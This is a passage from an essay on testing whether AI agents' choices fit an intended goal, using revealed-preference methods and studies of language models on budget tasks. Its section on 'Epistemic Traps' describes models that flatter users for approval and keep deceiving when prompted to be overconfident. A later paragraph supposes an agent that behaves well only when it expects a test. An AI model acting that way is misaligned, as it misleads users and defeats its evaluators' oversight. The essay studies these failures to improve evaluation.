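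When the scores are available, a tester can avoid the problem by reading them directly, since they don't depend on the temperature. Otherwise, the tester can repeat each question at a fixed temperature above zero. Buchanan and Foster did this at a temperature of 1 for models whose scores weren't available. The tester should also vary the order and wording, because repeating one prompt measures only the noise from drawing tokens. Varying the prompt can also reveal errors that the model would otherwise make every time.

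## Do the choices fit the intended goal?

A record of choices that satisfies GARP fits at least one goal, but the person who set the task usually cares about a particular one. If we can write that goal as a utility function, we can measure how far the choices fall short of it, and then how much of that shortfall would remain under the most favourable alternative goal.

### The money metric index

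Suppose an agent spent 12 credits on a bundle when another bundle, just as good, cost 9. The agent was 75% efficient and lost 25% of its budget. The *money metric index*, which Hal Varian proposed in 1990, makes this calculation for every choice, using one specified utility function to settle what "just as good" means. It then combines the losses, for instance by taking their mean. Halevy, Persitz and Zrill (2016), in *Parametric Recoverability of Preferences*, define the efficiency of choice *t* under a utility function *U* as

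(lowest cost at prices *p*ₜ of any bundle *y* with *U*(*y*) ≥ *U*(*x*ₜ)) / (*p*ₜ·*x*ₜ)

Our investor wants to maximise *a* × *b*. Doubling the budget doubles both quantities, so the best possible product quadruples. Since 12 credits can buy a product of at most 18, getting a product of *P* takes at least 12√(*P*/18) credits. Dividing this by the 12-credit budget gives the efficiency of the choice, √(*P*/18).

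Both bundles in Record 1 have a product of 13.5, so each choice is 0.866 efficient and the mean loss is about 0.134. Both bundles in Record 2 have a product of 10, so each choice is about 0.745 efficient and the mean loss is about 0.255. Echenique objected to reading the CCEI as a measure of waste because no utility function fits an inconsistent record. Here the investor supplies a utility function, so we can fairly call these losses waste by the investor's own standards.

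We could instead measure how far each bundle was from the right one. Halevy and colleagues tested which approach better recovers people's preferences. They used both methods to fit utility functions to 203 people's investment choices, then offered each person nine pairs of portfolios that the two functions ranked differently. The function fitted with the money metric predicted 54% of the choices, a small advantage, but it predicted 62.5% among the 29 people whom both methods classed as giving extra weight to the better outcome.

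### Splitting the loss in two

The main theorem of Halevy and colleagues connects this index to the Varian index, which measures the smallest separate budget cuts that restore GARP. They prove that the Varian index equals the lowest loss that any well-behaved utility function can achieve or approach. We can therefore write

loss under the intended objective = Varian index + remainder

The proof has two halves. A utility function's efficiencies are the largest shares of the budgets at which it fits all the choices. The choices therefore satisfy GARP at those shares, so the smallest cuts that restore GARP can't be larger than the function's loss. Conversely, if some set of cuts restores GARP, an extension of Afriat's theorem shows that some utility function fits the choices after those cuts, with a loss no larger than the cuts.

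Halevy and colleagues call the remainder *misspecification*, because a researcher may describe people with the wrong family of utility functions. An evaluator can replace the family with the intended objective, which gives the closest thing revealed preference theory has to a formula for separating mistakes from goals. The Varian index then measures the loss that no fixed goal can explain, and the remainder measures the extra loss from assuming the AI has the intended goal.

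| Mean loss | Record 1 | Record 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total under *a* × *b* | 0.134 | 0.255 |
| Inconsistency (Varian index) | 0 | 0.125 |
| Remainder | 0.134 | 0.130 |

We can't conclude from these figures that the agent in Record 1 had a different goal, or that about half of the loss in Record 2 came from mistakes and half from a different goal. Suppose the agent in Record 2 had the intended objective and made a mistake both times. Its whole loss of 0.255 would then be due to mistakes, yet the formula would put 0.130 of it in the remainder. That is almost the same remainder as in Record 1, whose agent may have been pursuing another goal without error.

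This happens because the Varian index is the smallest amount of error compatible with the data. We can restore GARP in Record 2 by cutting only one budget, so the index counts one choice as an error and the other as exactly what the agent wanted.

A single mistake may not register as inconsistency. Suppose an agent correctly buys (6, 3) at the first prices, then mistakenly buys (5, 2) at the second. It could not have afforded (6, 3) the second time, so its choices satisfy GARP and the whole loss goes into the remainder.

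The split also depends on how we combine the losses. Halevy and colleagues mainly use the root mean square, which gives more weight to large losses. We could also take the largest loss, which turns the Varian index into 1 minus the CCEI. In this table, each entry gives the inconsistency followed by the remainder:

| Method | Record 1 | Record 2 | One slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 + 0.134 | 0.125 + 0.130 | 0 + 0.127 |
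| Root mean square | 0 + 0.134 | 0.177 + 0.078 | 0 + 0.180 |
| Largest | 0 + 0.134 | 0.250 + 0.005 | 0 + 0.255 |

If we use the largest loss, Record 2's remainder is almost zero, and the two records look very different. But the agent that made one mistake has no measured inconsistency under any of the three methods, and under two of them its remainder is larger than Record 1's.

If the agent has a fixed goal, the inconsistency part is a lower limit on the loss its mistakes cause by its own standards, whatever that goal is. The other part may come from a different goal, from further mistakes, or from a false belief that the agent applied every time. Halevy and colleagues note that the budget cuts themselves could represent wasted money, options the agent never considered or measurement error, and they see no clear reason to favour one interpretation.

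### Would the agent have preferred the right bundle?

*Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* proves that when a record violates GARP, no well-behaved utility function achieves the Varian index exactly. This may limit what we can learn by finding the best-fitting function and comparing it with the intended one.

Record 2 shows why. If a function makes (2, 5) the best choice at the first prices, it must rank (2, 5) strictly above (5, 2), which was cheaper. At the second prices, (2, 5) costs 9 credits, so something costing slightly less than 9 would still have been as good as the (5, 2) that the agent bought. The loss on that choice is therefore always more than 25%, though some functions bring it as close to 25% as we like.

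The paper's solution is to compare two bundles only when all the functions that fit well enough rank them the same way. We can use this to ask whether the agent would have preferred the bundle the investor wanted.

Under any function that achieves Record 2's CCEI of 0.75, each bundle the agent bought is at least as good as everything that cost up to 9 credits at the time, including the other bundle. The two bundles must therefore be equally good. The investor's choice at the first prices, (6, 3), contains more of both assets than (5, 2), so it is better than (5, 2) and also better than the (2, 5) that the agent bought instead. On this analysis, the agent chose wrongly by its own standards. In Record 1, by contrast, every function that fits ranks the agent's purchases at least as high as the right ones, because the agent could have afforded them.

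This difference between the records is more useful than the size of the remainder, but it isn't conclusive. Relying on it means assuming that the agent in Record 2 had one goal throughout. It also depends on the index. Some of the functions that come close to the Varian index make (2, 5) the agent's favourite at the first prices, so with that index we can't say that the agent would have preferred (6, 3).

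### Testing a class of goals

A tester often can't write down the intended goal exactly. The investor may know that the two states are equally likely and that only the payoff matters, but have no formula for how much risk to take. The tester can then check whether the choices fit at least one goal that meets these conditions.

One such class contains the goals that respect *first-order stochastic dominance*. One bundle dominates another if its chance of reaching each payoff level is at least as high, and higher for at least one level. When two states are equally likely, a goal respects dominance if more is always better and swapping the two payoffs makes no difference. A smaller class contains the expected utility functions, such as the investor's expected logarithm.

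*A Comprehensive Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Nishimura, Ok and Quah, 2017) extends Afriat's theorem to utility functions that must have particular properties. When the utility function must respect dominance, the resulting test is a stricter version of GARP. With two equally likely states, we can run it by adding the mirror image of every bundle, treating the two as equally good, and looking for contradictions as before.

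Record 1 fails this test even though it satisfies GARP, because the mirror image of the agent's first bundle was 1.5 credits cheaper. The agent therefore appears to strictly prefer the bundle to its mirror image, which no goal in the class allows. To remove the contradiction, we have to shrink the budget to 10.5 credits, or 0.875 of its original size.

Expected utility is harder to test because each budget contains infinitely many bundles. Polisson, Quah and Renou (2017), in *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty*, prove that checking a finite grid is enough. In their example, someone buys (2, 5), (6, 1) and (4, 3) from three budgets. These purchases contain the payoffs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the method adds 0. The tester then looks for utilities for these seven payoffs, with larger payoffs getting higher utilities, that make each purchase at least as good as every affordable bundle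 on the grid. This is a finite list of linear inequalities, which a computer can solve.

Checking only the grid is enough because the value of a payoff can stay almost flat between the observed levels and rise steeply just before each level. Rounding down the payoffs of any other affordable bundle then gives a grid bundle that is also affordable and worth almost as much. The method also works on shrunken budgets, so it can give an efficiency score for each class.

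We can find the expected utility scores for our records by hand. Suppose each of the first 4 credits of a payoff is worth 2 points and each further credit is worth 1. Under this goal, the agent in Record 1 could have matched its first purchase for 10.5 credits, and its second purchase was the best available. The agent in Record 2 could have matched each of its purchases for 9 credits. The resulting efficiencies equal the dominance scores, so no expected utility function can give higher ones.

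| Goals allowed | Record 1 | Record 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Any well-behaved goal | 1 | 0.75 |
| Goals that respect dominance | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| Expected utility | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| The intended objective, *a* × *b* | 0.866 | 0.745 |

Record 2's choices don't fully fit any goal. Record 1's choices fall short of a full fit only when we require the agent to treat the two states alike, and also specifying the investor's attitude to risk makes little difference. This suggests that the problem in Record 1 is the agent's preference for state B rather than its appetite for risk. The evidence is weaker if we average the two choices, because the 2-point rule has a mean loss of 0.0625, slightly less than half the total of 0.134.

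Economists generally regard violations of dominance as mistakes, as Dembo and colleagues point out in *Ever Since Allais*. This assumption is reasonable for a person who invests their own money and knows the odds. It is riskier for an AI agent, because an agent whose developer had trained it to promote asset B would violate dominance on purpose.

The test also requires the tester to know the odds. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo and colleagues add a more lenient score for experiments in which people learn only some of the odds. This score allows for several possible sets of odds.

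### How people's choices divide up

Polisson and colleagues applied these tests to an experiment by Choi, Fisman, Gale and Kariv, in which 93 people each divided a budget between two assets 50 times. Dembo and colleagues ran similar tests on the 168 people in their three-asset experiment. The table shows the share of people who scored at least about 0.95:

| Goals allowed | Two assets, equal odds | Two assets, unequal odds | Three assets, equal odds |
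|---|---|---|---|
| Any well-behaved goal | 68% | 63% | 63% |
| Goals that respect dominance | 49% | 57% | 28% |
| Expected utility | 38% | 26% | 16% |

The step at which people fail depends on the task. With three assets, many more people failed at the dominance step than at the expected utility step. With two assets and unequal odds, it was the other way round. A tester who finds that an AI agent fails at one step should therefore check whether it also fails at that step in a differently designed task.

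Halevy and colleagues applied their decomposition to the 47 people in the same two-asset experiment who faced equal odds. They had no intended objective to test, so they used a family of functions of the form

γ*w*(better payoff) + (1 − γ)*w*(worse payoff)

where *w* gives the value of a payoff and γ is the weight on the better outcome. They chose the member of the family that fitted each person best.

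Two subjects show why it helps to separate the parts of the loss. One never violated GARP, but even the best function in the family implied a loss of 13.2%. Another violated GARP 114 times, yet had a total loss of only 5.6%, about half of it from inconsistency. The family therefore described the second subject's choices better, even though they were less consistent.

The remainder was usually by far the larger part of the loss. It made up more than 90% for 26 of the 38 people whose Varian index the researchers could calculate reliably, and less than half for only one. In the researchers' own experiment, it made up more than 90% for 149 of 200 people. These figures don't show that people rarely make mistakes, because the Varian index counts as little error as possible and the people left out for lack of a reliable index tended to be less consistent.

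Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi (2026), in *What Does Structural Noise Measure?*, used the decomposition to examine another common way of measuring error. Researchers often fit a utility function with a "noise" parameter, which measures how widely choices scatter around the best one, and treat noise as a sign of poor decision-making. Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi estimated this noise for people in four investment experiments, using a similar family of utility functions.

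Both parts of the loss predicted the noise. An increase of 0.01 in the remainder was associated with an increase of about 0.023 in estimated noise, and the same increase in inconsistency was associated with an increase of about 0.019. The remainder still predicted noise among the 208 people with no measured inconsistency. The researchers then used three of the experiments to predict the noise of 535 people in the fourth, a representative Dutch sample. Inconsistency alone explained 33% of the variation between people, and both parts together explained 82%.

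A simulation shows how an orderly agent can look noisy. Some simulated investors followed a rule of securing 10 tokens in both states, when they could afford it, and spending the rest on the cheaper asset. No function in the fitted family reproduces this rule. With small random errors that brought their CCEI to 0.97, these investors had an average estimated noise of 0.217. Investors whose goal belonged to the family averaged only 0.034 at the same CCEI. When larger errors lowered their CCEI to 0.88, they averaged 0.121, so the rule-followers looked noisier even though their choices were more consistent.

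Some evidence suggests that the inconsistent part reflects ability. In the two experiments that included cognitive tests, people with higher test scores had less estimated noise, but the scores did not predict estimated attitudes to risk. Most of the difference in noise disappeared among people with equal CCEI scores. This comparison held the CCEI constant rather than the remainder, so it does not show how much of the remainder also reflects limited ability.

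All four experiments used the same kind of task, so the numbers may differ in other settings. But the problem can arise whenever a researcher estimates a goal and a level of noise together, as Buchanan and Foster did with language models. If their method estimates that a model chooses almost at random between similar portfolios, the model may be unreliable, or it may have a steady preference that their formula for risk can't represent.

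## Can a steady error look like a different goal?

Random errors produce signs such as contradictory choices or varying answers to the same question. An agent that makes the same mistake every time shows neither. In Record 1, the agent put 3 of its 12 credits into asset A and 9 into asset B at both sets of prices. Two very different agents would make these same choices.

The mistaken agent has the intended objective but wrongly gives state A a probability of one quarter. It maximises

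¼ log *a* + ¾ log *b*

The agent that favours B knows that the states are equally likely, but cares three times as much about its payoff in state B. It maximises

½ log *a* + ½ × 3 log *b*

This is twice the first formula, so it ranks all bundles in the same order. The two agents therefore make the same choice at any prices and with any budget. One has a competence failure and the other a goal failure, but no consistency test can tell them apart. Allowing for errors that average to zero doesn't help, because the mistaken agent always errs in the same direction.

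### Probability times value

A state's influence on the agent's choices depends on its probability multiplied by how much the agent values payoffs there. In Record 1, this product is three times as large for state B as for state A. Many combinations give that ratio:

| Probability the agent gives state A | Value of payoffs in B relative to A |
|---|---|
| 90% | 27 times |
| 75% | 9 times |
| 50% | 3 times |
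| 25% | The same |
| 10% | One third |

*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) gives the general result. Suppose we replace an agent's belief with any other that gives every state a probability above zero, and multiply the utility in each state by that state's old probability divided by its new one. Every option keeps the same expected utility, so even a complete list of the agent's preferences would not reveal what it believes.

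Economists who study people have long faced this problem. In Tsakas's example, a man has a serious neurological illness, and his wife can pay $10,000 for insurance that pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover. Suppose she doesn't mind risk and finds the insurance exactly worth its price. If money is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovering. If money is worth three times as much to her when he is well and they can spend it together, she must think his chance is 75%.

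Economists usually assume that money is worth the same in every state. Leonard Savage, whose theory of subjective probability relies on this assumption, admitted to Robert Aumann that "the problem is serious" but said he would live with it until something better came along. We can't use the assumption to decide whether the agent in Record 1 has the wrong goal, because it assumes from the start that the agent doesn't favour state B, though it may be reasonable for someone betting on a stranger's coin toss. We can't confirm it from the choices either. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) points out that ordinary choices can show that such a utility function fits, but not that the agent really has it.

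### Fitting a belief and a utility function together

If we do make the assumption, we can test whether any combination of a belief and a utility function fits the agent's choices. The expected utility tests in the last section took the odds as known. The test in *Savage in the Market* (Echenique and Saito, 2015) allows any fixed belief about the odds and any utility function for money that makes the agent risk-averse or indifferent to risk.

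They start from the first-order conditions, which here make the probability of a state times the extra utility of one more credit there proportional to the price of the asset that pays in that state. Dividing the conditions for one choice by those for another cancels the unknown probabilities and leaves only prices and extra utilities. Since the agent doesn't love risk, an extra credit can't be worth more at a higher payoff than at a lower one. For two states and two choices, Echenique and Saito show that this leaves two conditions:

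- If the agent bought more of A on one occasion and more of B on the other, A must have been no dearer, relative to B, on the occasion when it bought more of A.
- If one bundle contains more A than B and the other contains more B than A, A must have been no dearer, relative to B, when the agent bought the bundle with more A than B.

Record 1 meets the first condition because the agent bought more of A when A was cheaper. The second condition doesn't apply, because both bundles contain more B than A. Record 2 fails both conditions because the agent bought more of each asset when it cost more than the other.

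Echenique and Saito extend the conditions to any number of states and choices, and a computer can check them quickly. Andrews adds a score between 0 and 1. Under this score, one payoff counts as larger than another only if it is still larger after being multiplied by a given factor. Record 1 scores a perfect 1. In Record 2, the contradictions all involve payoffs of 5 and 2, so they disappear once the factor falls to 2/5, which gives a score of 0.4. Andrews found no tests of this kind on language models.

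The test can detect some goals that depend on the state. Suppose an agent with 12 credits buys (5, 2) at prices (2, 1), and with 30 credits buys (6, 12) at prices (1, 2). If payoffs are equally valuable in both states, the first purchase makes sense only if state A is at least twice as likely as state B, and the second only if B is at least twice as likely as A, so no fixed belief explains both. But an agent that first wants 5 or 6 credits in state A, and then as many as possible in state B, could make both purchases. Echenique and Saito prove that when utility can differ between states, only the first of their conditions remains. These purchases satisfy that condition. The test can't detect a goal that multiplies the value of every payoff in one state by the same number, as in Record 1.

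With enough budgets, we can recover both the belief and the utility function if a given payoff is equally valuable in both states. We already know from Record 1 that the agent gives state A a probability of at most one third, because it bought more B than A when B cost twice as much. At prices (1, 3), the agent would buy 3 units of each asset. An extra credit would then be worth the same in both states, so the ratio of the prices must equal the agent's odds, which are 1 to 3. Once we know the odds, we can use its other choices to work out how the value of an extra credit changes with the payoff, which gives the utility function. But the agent that favours B would also buy 3 units of each at these prices, and we would wrongly conclude that it had misjudged the odds.

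Many people may have no single belief to recover. *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Echenique, Imai and Saito, 2019) found that most subjects' choices were consistent with some utility function. The subjects responded to price changes in the direction that subjective expected utility theory predicts, but not to the degree needed to fit it.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

A false belief about the odds is only one kind of steady error. An agent might also plan only one step ahead, or give too much weight to the first number it sees. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) cover all such errors by modelling an agent as a *reward function*, which is its goal, and a *planner*, which is everything that turns the goal into behaviour, including reasoning, biases and false beliefs. Together these produce a *policy*,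 which specifies what the agent does in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether someone who knows an agent's entire policy can work out its planner and reward function. They prove that the policy alone doesn't rule out any reward function, since the agent could have a planner that produces the same policy whatever the reward function is. Watching the agent for longer can't help, because the observer in this argument already knows everything it would do.

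They were writing about AI systems that try to learn what people want, but the argument applies to any agent. Suppose we know that our investing agent always spends a quarter of its budget on A. This policy fits an agent that:

- has the intended objective and a false belief about the odds;
- favours state B and plans perfectly;
- has no goal and follows a fixed rule;
- wants only to make exactly these choices;
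- wants the investor to do badly, but has the same false belief and always picks the option that serves its own goal worst.

Some of these explanations are absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't rule them out by choosing the simplest one. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes its planner and reward function.

1. Running the planner on the reward function gives the policy. A program for the pair therefore needs only a short addition to produce the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
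2. A few extra lines turn a program for the policy into an agent with no goal, or into one that wants only to make these choices. These explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
3. Reversing both the goal and the planner also takes only a few lines. The agent that wants the opposite and always fails is therefore about as simple as the sensible agent it mirrors.

The argument assumes a programming language that can express these operations briefly. Someone could invent a language that expresses the right explanation in a single character, but they would have to know the right explanation first.

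Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible explanation of a person's behavior is more complex than the absurd ones, because it must specify the strength of every bias. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their claim about complexity is a conjecture, and it may be false for simpler agents. The shortest description of our investing agent could well be a goal plus a belief. Even then, the sensible explanation would only be about as simple as the absurd ones, so we still couldn't use simplicity to identify it.

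### Adding assumptions about the planner

People often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they can't have learned from behaviour alone. Someone evaluating an AI needs such assumptions too.

A common assumption is that the agent picks better options more often, as in the logit model. This works for random errors, but leads to wrong conclusions when the agent repeats the same mistake. An analyst who applied the model to Record 1 with the true odds would attribute the pattern to a preference for state B.

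*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) makes the stronger assumption that an AI agent is perfectly rational and that its goal is a weighted sum of features the tester also knows. Under that assumption, a short test can prove that the agent's goal leads to the right behaviour. The tester can ask, for example, about the agent's reward function or about which of two courses of action it prefers. Asking only what the agent would do is not enough for exact verification. The mistaken agent in our example is not perfectly rational, so we could not use the test to find out why it fails.

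If we know which mistake an agent tends to make, the mistake can even help us infer its goals. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person would walk away from a hole whichever of two rewards they preferred, so their choice doesn't show which one that is. An optimist would take the risk and head for the reward they like better, which lets us infer their preference.

Testers can also try to learn the agent's biases instead of assuming them. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, early work of this kind used a flexible model of the planner that started close to noisy rationality and then adapted to a systematically irrational agent. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) takes this approach. If we know the agent's goal on some tasks, its behaviour there shows how it plans, which we can use on tasks where its goal is in doubt.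 If our agent underestimates state A by the same amount on tasks where we are sure it wants the right thing, a false belief becomes the better explanation of Record 1. This works only if the bias carries over between tasks and we are right about the agent's goal on the first set. An agent that pursues the intended objective only when it expects a test could mislead us on both points.

### Misread menus

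Two recent models describe AI agents that choose well given a wrong picture of their situation. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) models an AI that is wrong about which options are available. For example, a user asks for the most interesting economics paper on political polarisation, and the AI recommends one from a political science journal because it interprets "economics" too broadly.

The AI in this model has a fixed ranking of all options and picks the best one from the menu as it perceives it. Its misreadings must be stable, and adding options to the real menu can never remove any from the perceived menu. Suppose the AI picks *y* from a small menu and *x* from a larger one that contains the small one. It must have seen *y* on the larger menu too, so it prefers *x* to *y*. Kops and Tsakas prove that an AI's choices fit the model exactly when preferences inferred this way never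 form a cycle.

An AI's choices usually fit several rankings of the options. In one example with three options, we can learn only that the AI prefers *x* to *y*, and *z* could come anywhere in the ranking. An AI's recommendations can therefore all suit the user even though the AI ranks the options differently from the user.

Kops and Tsakas also give a condition under which we can recover both the AI's ranking and its misreading. The condition is that one menu, as the AI understands it, includes another only when the real menu does too. They show that the AI can then only have mixed up the labels, for instance by reading *x* as *y*, *y* as *z* and *z* as *x*. Suppose this AI prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z*. It will read a menu of *x* and *y* as *y* and *z* and pick *y*, which looks like the opposite preference. But if the tester offers it *x* alone, it will still answer "*y*". This exposes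 the mix-up, because preferences can't affect the answer when there is only one option.

This is a useful way to separate mistakes from goals when such questions exist, but it depends on the model's assumption that an AI never deliberately recommends something that isn't on the menu. The results also assume that we see the AI's choice from every possible menu and that the AI always gives the same answer to the same question, which language models often don't.

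### Beliefs that evidence can't correct

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that learn from experience but can't represent the world accurately. Each agent has a fixed utility function and a limited set of theories about its environment. It adopts the theory that best fits what it has seen, takes the best action according to that theory, and learns from the results.

In their main example, a language model whose goal is approval can either agree with a user who is wrong or correct the user. Suppose reviewers approve of 60% of its agreeable answers and would approve of 80% of honest ones, but the model has a fixed assumption that these two rates add up to 100%. If it always agrees, it observes 60% approval and infers that honesty would get 40%. It therefore keeps agreeing and never collects the evidence that would correct this estimate.

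Xu and colleagues prove that honesty is the only behaviour that can last in this model if and only if reviewers approve of more than half of honest answers and fewer than half of agreeable ones. When both rates are below half, the agent keeps switching, because each disappointment makes the other option look better. An agent with accurate beliefs would choose honesty whenever honesty got more approval, but it would still flatter users if flattery got more. If the person who set the task wanted the truth, that flattery would be a goal failure that correcting the agent's beliefs would not fix.

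In a second model, an agent chooses between honesty and deception. It gets 10 for honesty, 100 for successful deception and -100 for getting caught, so deception is worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below 45%. Suppose the true chance is higher. Xu and colleagues prove that an agent that can only consider chances below 45% will go on deceiving however often it gets caught, while one that can only consider chances above 45% will stay honest. If the agent can consider chances on either side of 45%, honesty can last, but the agent may still try deception, because it learns nothing about the risk while it is honest.

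Researchers tested these predictions on six language models, using prompts to induce different views of the risk of getting caught. With an overconfident prompt, the models chose deception almost every time, even as that risk approached 100%. With a pessimistic prompt, they almost never did, even when there was no risk. These results fit the theory, but the models may have been following the prompts rather than acting on firm beliefs.

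The theory also assumes that the agent's utility function is fixed and its beliefs are wrong, but an agent with correct beliefs and a different goal could behave the same way. Suppose an agent correctly puts its chance of getting caught at 60%, but getting caught lowers its utility by only 40. Its expected utility from deception is 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 40 = 16, which is more than the 10 it gets from honesty. *Epistemic Traps* therefore shows that false beliefs could sustain deception, but not that they are the cause when a real model deceives.

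### Telling the agent the odds

We can tell the two explanations of Record 1 apart by informing the agent that the two states are equally likely. The mistaken agent should then buy the right bundles, (6, 3) and (3, 6). The agent that favours B already knew the odds, so it should keep buying (3, 4.5) and (1.5, 9).

This works only if the information changes the agent's beliefs and not its preferences. An agent might take the remark about the odds as a hint that the investor wants a balanced portfolio, and change its choice even though its beliefs were already right. We would then mistake a goal failure for a competence failure. The agent must also believe what we tell it. If it clings to a false belief like the overconfident agents in *Epistemic Traps*, it will keep making the same choice, and we will mistake that belief for a goal.

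We can check whether the agent uses the information by changing the real odds and telling it the new ones. Suppose we make state A four times as likely as state B:

| Share of the budget spent on A | Before | Told "equally likely" | Told "A is four times as likely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, accepts the information | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| Favours B, accepts the information | 25% | 25% | 57% |
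| False belief, ignores the information | 25% | 25% | 25% |

An agent may also have both a mistaken belief and a different goal. If it moved from 25% to 40% when told that the states were equally likely, we could infer that it had given state A a probability of one third and that it values payoffs in state B 1.5 times as much as payoffs in state A. Yamin and colleagues have tried this kind of intervention on language models.

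We would still be unable to identify one kind of mistaken agent. Suppose an agent always assumes that the odds of state B relative to state A are three times what we tell it. It would spend 25% and then 57% of its budget on A, exactly like the agent that favours B.

Tsakas's method can separate even these two with bets on a second event that the agent has no reason to care about. Suppose we toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, we make state A occur, and if it lands tails, we leave the state to chance as before. We then let the agent divide a budget between equally priced bets on heads and tails. Each bet pays only if it is correct and state A occurs. If the agent thinks state A normally has a probability of one quarter, heads is four times as likely as tails once A has occurred, so it should put 80% of its money on heads. If it knows the normal probability is one half, heads is only twice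 as likely, and it should put two thirds on heads. Any extra concern for state B makes no difference, because neither bet pays there.

This lets us assume only that the agent doesn't care how the coin lands, which is a weaker assumption than that it values both states equally. But the agent also has to work out how the coin and the state are related, and if it gets that wrong, we will infer the wrong belief from its bets.

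## What have consistency tests found in language models?

Since 2023, researchers have run consistency tests on dozens of language models. The results range from near-perfect scores to choices that are hard to tell from random ones. Most studies gave the model no intended objective, so they can show whether its choices fit some goal, but not whether that goal is the intended one. Several studies also changed the wording or format of the task, which gives some evidence about mistakes.

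### GPT-3.5 and the budget tasks

The earliest of these studies, *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, by Yiting Chen, Tracy Xiao Liu, You Shan and Songfa Zhong, tested GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in 2023. The researchers told the model to act as a human decision maker and choose what it liked most. In each task, it divided 100 points between two goods at randomly generated prices. The task had four versions, each with a different pair of goods: two risky assets like our investor's, money today and money in a month, money for itself and money for a stranger, and meat and tomatoes. The researchers did 100 runs of each version, with 25 tasks per run. They also gave the tasks to 347 people from a representative American sample.

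| | Risk | Time | Sharing | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 runs with no GARP violation | 95 | 89 | 81 | 92 |
| Mean CCEI, GPT-3.5 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Mean CCEI, people | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| GPT-3.5, prices restated | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
| GPT-3.5, 11 listed options | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |

The passes were not luck, since 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated GARP on the same design. The model also bought relatively less of a good when its relative price rose. The correlation between relative price and relative quantity was between −0.95 and −0.99, much stronger than in people. A simple habit could still explain this correlation, because an agent that always spends half its points on each good has a correlation of exactly −1.

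The fitted preferences suggest that GPT-3.5 deviated slightly from halving its points. With our investor's 12 credits and prices (1, 2), an agent with GPT-3.5's fitted attitude to risk would spend about 8 credits on the cheaper asset and buy roughly (8, 2). It would be perfectly consistent, but it would take more risk than our investor wants and get a product of 16 instead of 18.

### Restated prices and listed options

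The last two rows of the table show results when the researchers presented the tasks differently. The original prompts gave prices as "1 point = X units", and one variation gave them as "Y points = 1 unit". In another, the model had to pick one of 11 bundles on the budget line instead of naming its own. The model's scores fell in every domain. People's scores also fell in some domains, but by less.

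Restating the prices didn't change the goods or the budgets, so a model with a fixed goal had no reason to choose differently. If a model did, either it handled the new wording badly or any goal it had depended on the wording.

Chen and her co-authors suggest that GPT-3.5 defaulted to phrases common in its training text, such as "50-50 split", when the prices looked unfamiliar. But splitting evenly can't by itself lower the score, because an agent that always divides its points or its quantities evenly satisfies GARP.

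A more specific mistake fits the data better. Suppose the model read "Y points = 1 unit" as "Y units = 1 point", which makes the expensive good look cheap. On our budgets, an agent with GPT-3.5's fitted attitude to risk would then buy about (4, 4) at both sets of prices, so its quantities would no longer respond to prices. GPT-3.5's quantities hardly responded in the experiment, where the correlation for risky assets went from −0.984 to −0.053. In the sharing task the correlation became positive, at 0.267, so the model tended to buy relatively more of whichever payoff was more expensive, and few goals would make that a sensible choice.

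An agent that misread every price this way would still be consistent, so misreading explains the lower scores only if the model misread the prices in just some rounds or made other errors as well. The lower scores with restated prices still look more like a competence failure than a change of goal. The case would be much stronger if a test showed that the model couldn't reliably convert the prices.

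The results with listed options are harder to interpret because a list may leave out the bundle an agent likes best, which can make even a perfect maximiser violate GARP. But if the 11 options are evenly spaced from one end of the budget line to the other, a maximiser that wants more of both goods can't have a CCEI below 0.9. For any bundle that costs less than 90% of the budget, the list then contains an option with at least as much of both goods and more of one, so the maximiser must prefer its choice to that bundle. Depending on the domain, between 32% and 55% of GPT-3.5's runs scored below 0.9.

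With lists, the model also put everything into one good more often, and the researchers suspect that it tended to pick the first or last option. It would have passed if it had always chosen the same good, or always the cheaper one, so it must have chosen on some less stable basis. We can't tell from the scores whether it was responding to the position of the options or misjudging their value.

### Later models and assigned roles

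*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* repeated the risk and sharing tasks in 2025 with four newer models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had mean scores of at least 0.994 in both tasks. The much smaller Llama 3.1 (8B) and Qwen 2.5 (7B) scored between 0.953 and 0.994. These small models did worse when they had to answer all 25 questions at once or choose from 21 listed options. The study reports no such weakness in the two large models, so GPT-3.5's trouble with lists may have been a limitation of models from its generation.

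In the standard version, each new question came with the whole preceding conversation, so a model could see its earlier answers and repeat whatever rule it had used. The high scores therefore don't show that a model would choose the same way in separate conversations.

The researchers also assigned the models characters of different ages, genders, education levels, ethnicities and occupations. None of these traits had a significant effect on the CCEI in 112 comparisons. In separate games about sharing and risk, however, the assigned character did change what the models chose. This suggests that a prompt can change a model's preferences while leaving its choices as each character consistent.

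Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, reports a very different result. Wen tested OpenAI's o1-mini in three roles, with 100 runs of 25 choices for each role. The mean CCEI was 0.916 for a basic agent, 0.298 for an economist and 0.127 for a biotechnology expert. Wen concludes that specialised agents pursue the standards of their field, such as safety, at the expense of economic rationality.

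Even if the figures were right, this explanation would be incomplete, because an agent that cared only about safety would still have a goal, and its choices could satisfy GARP perfectly.

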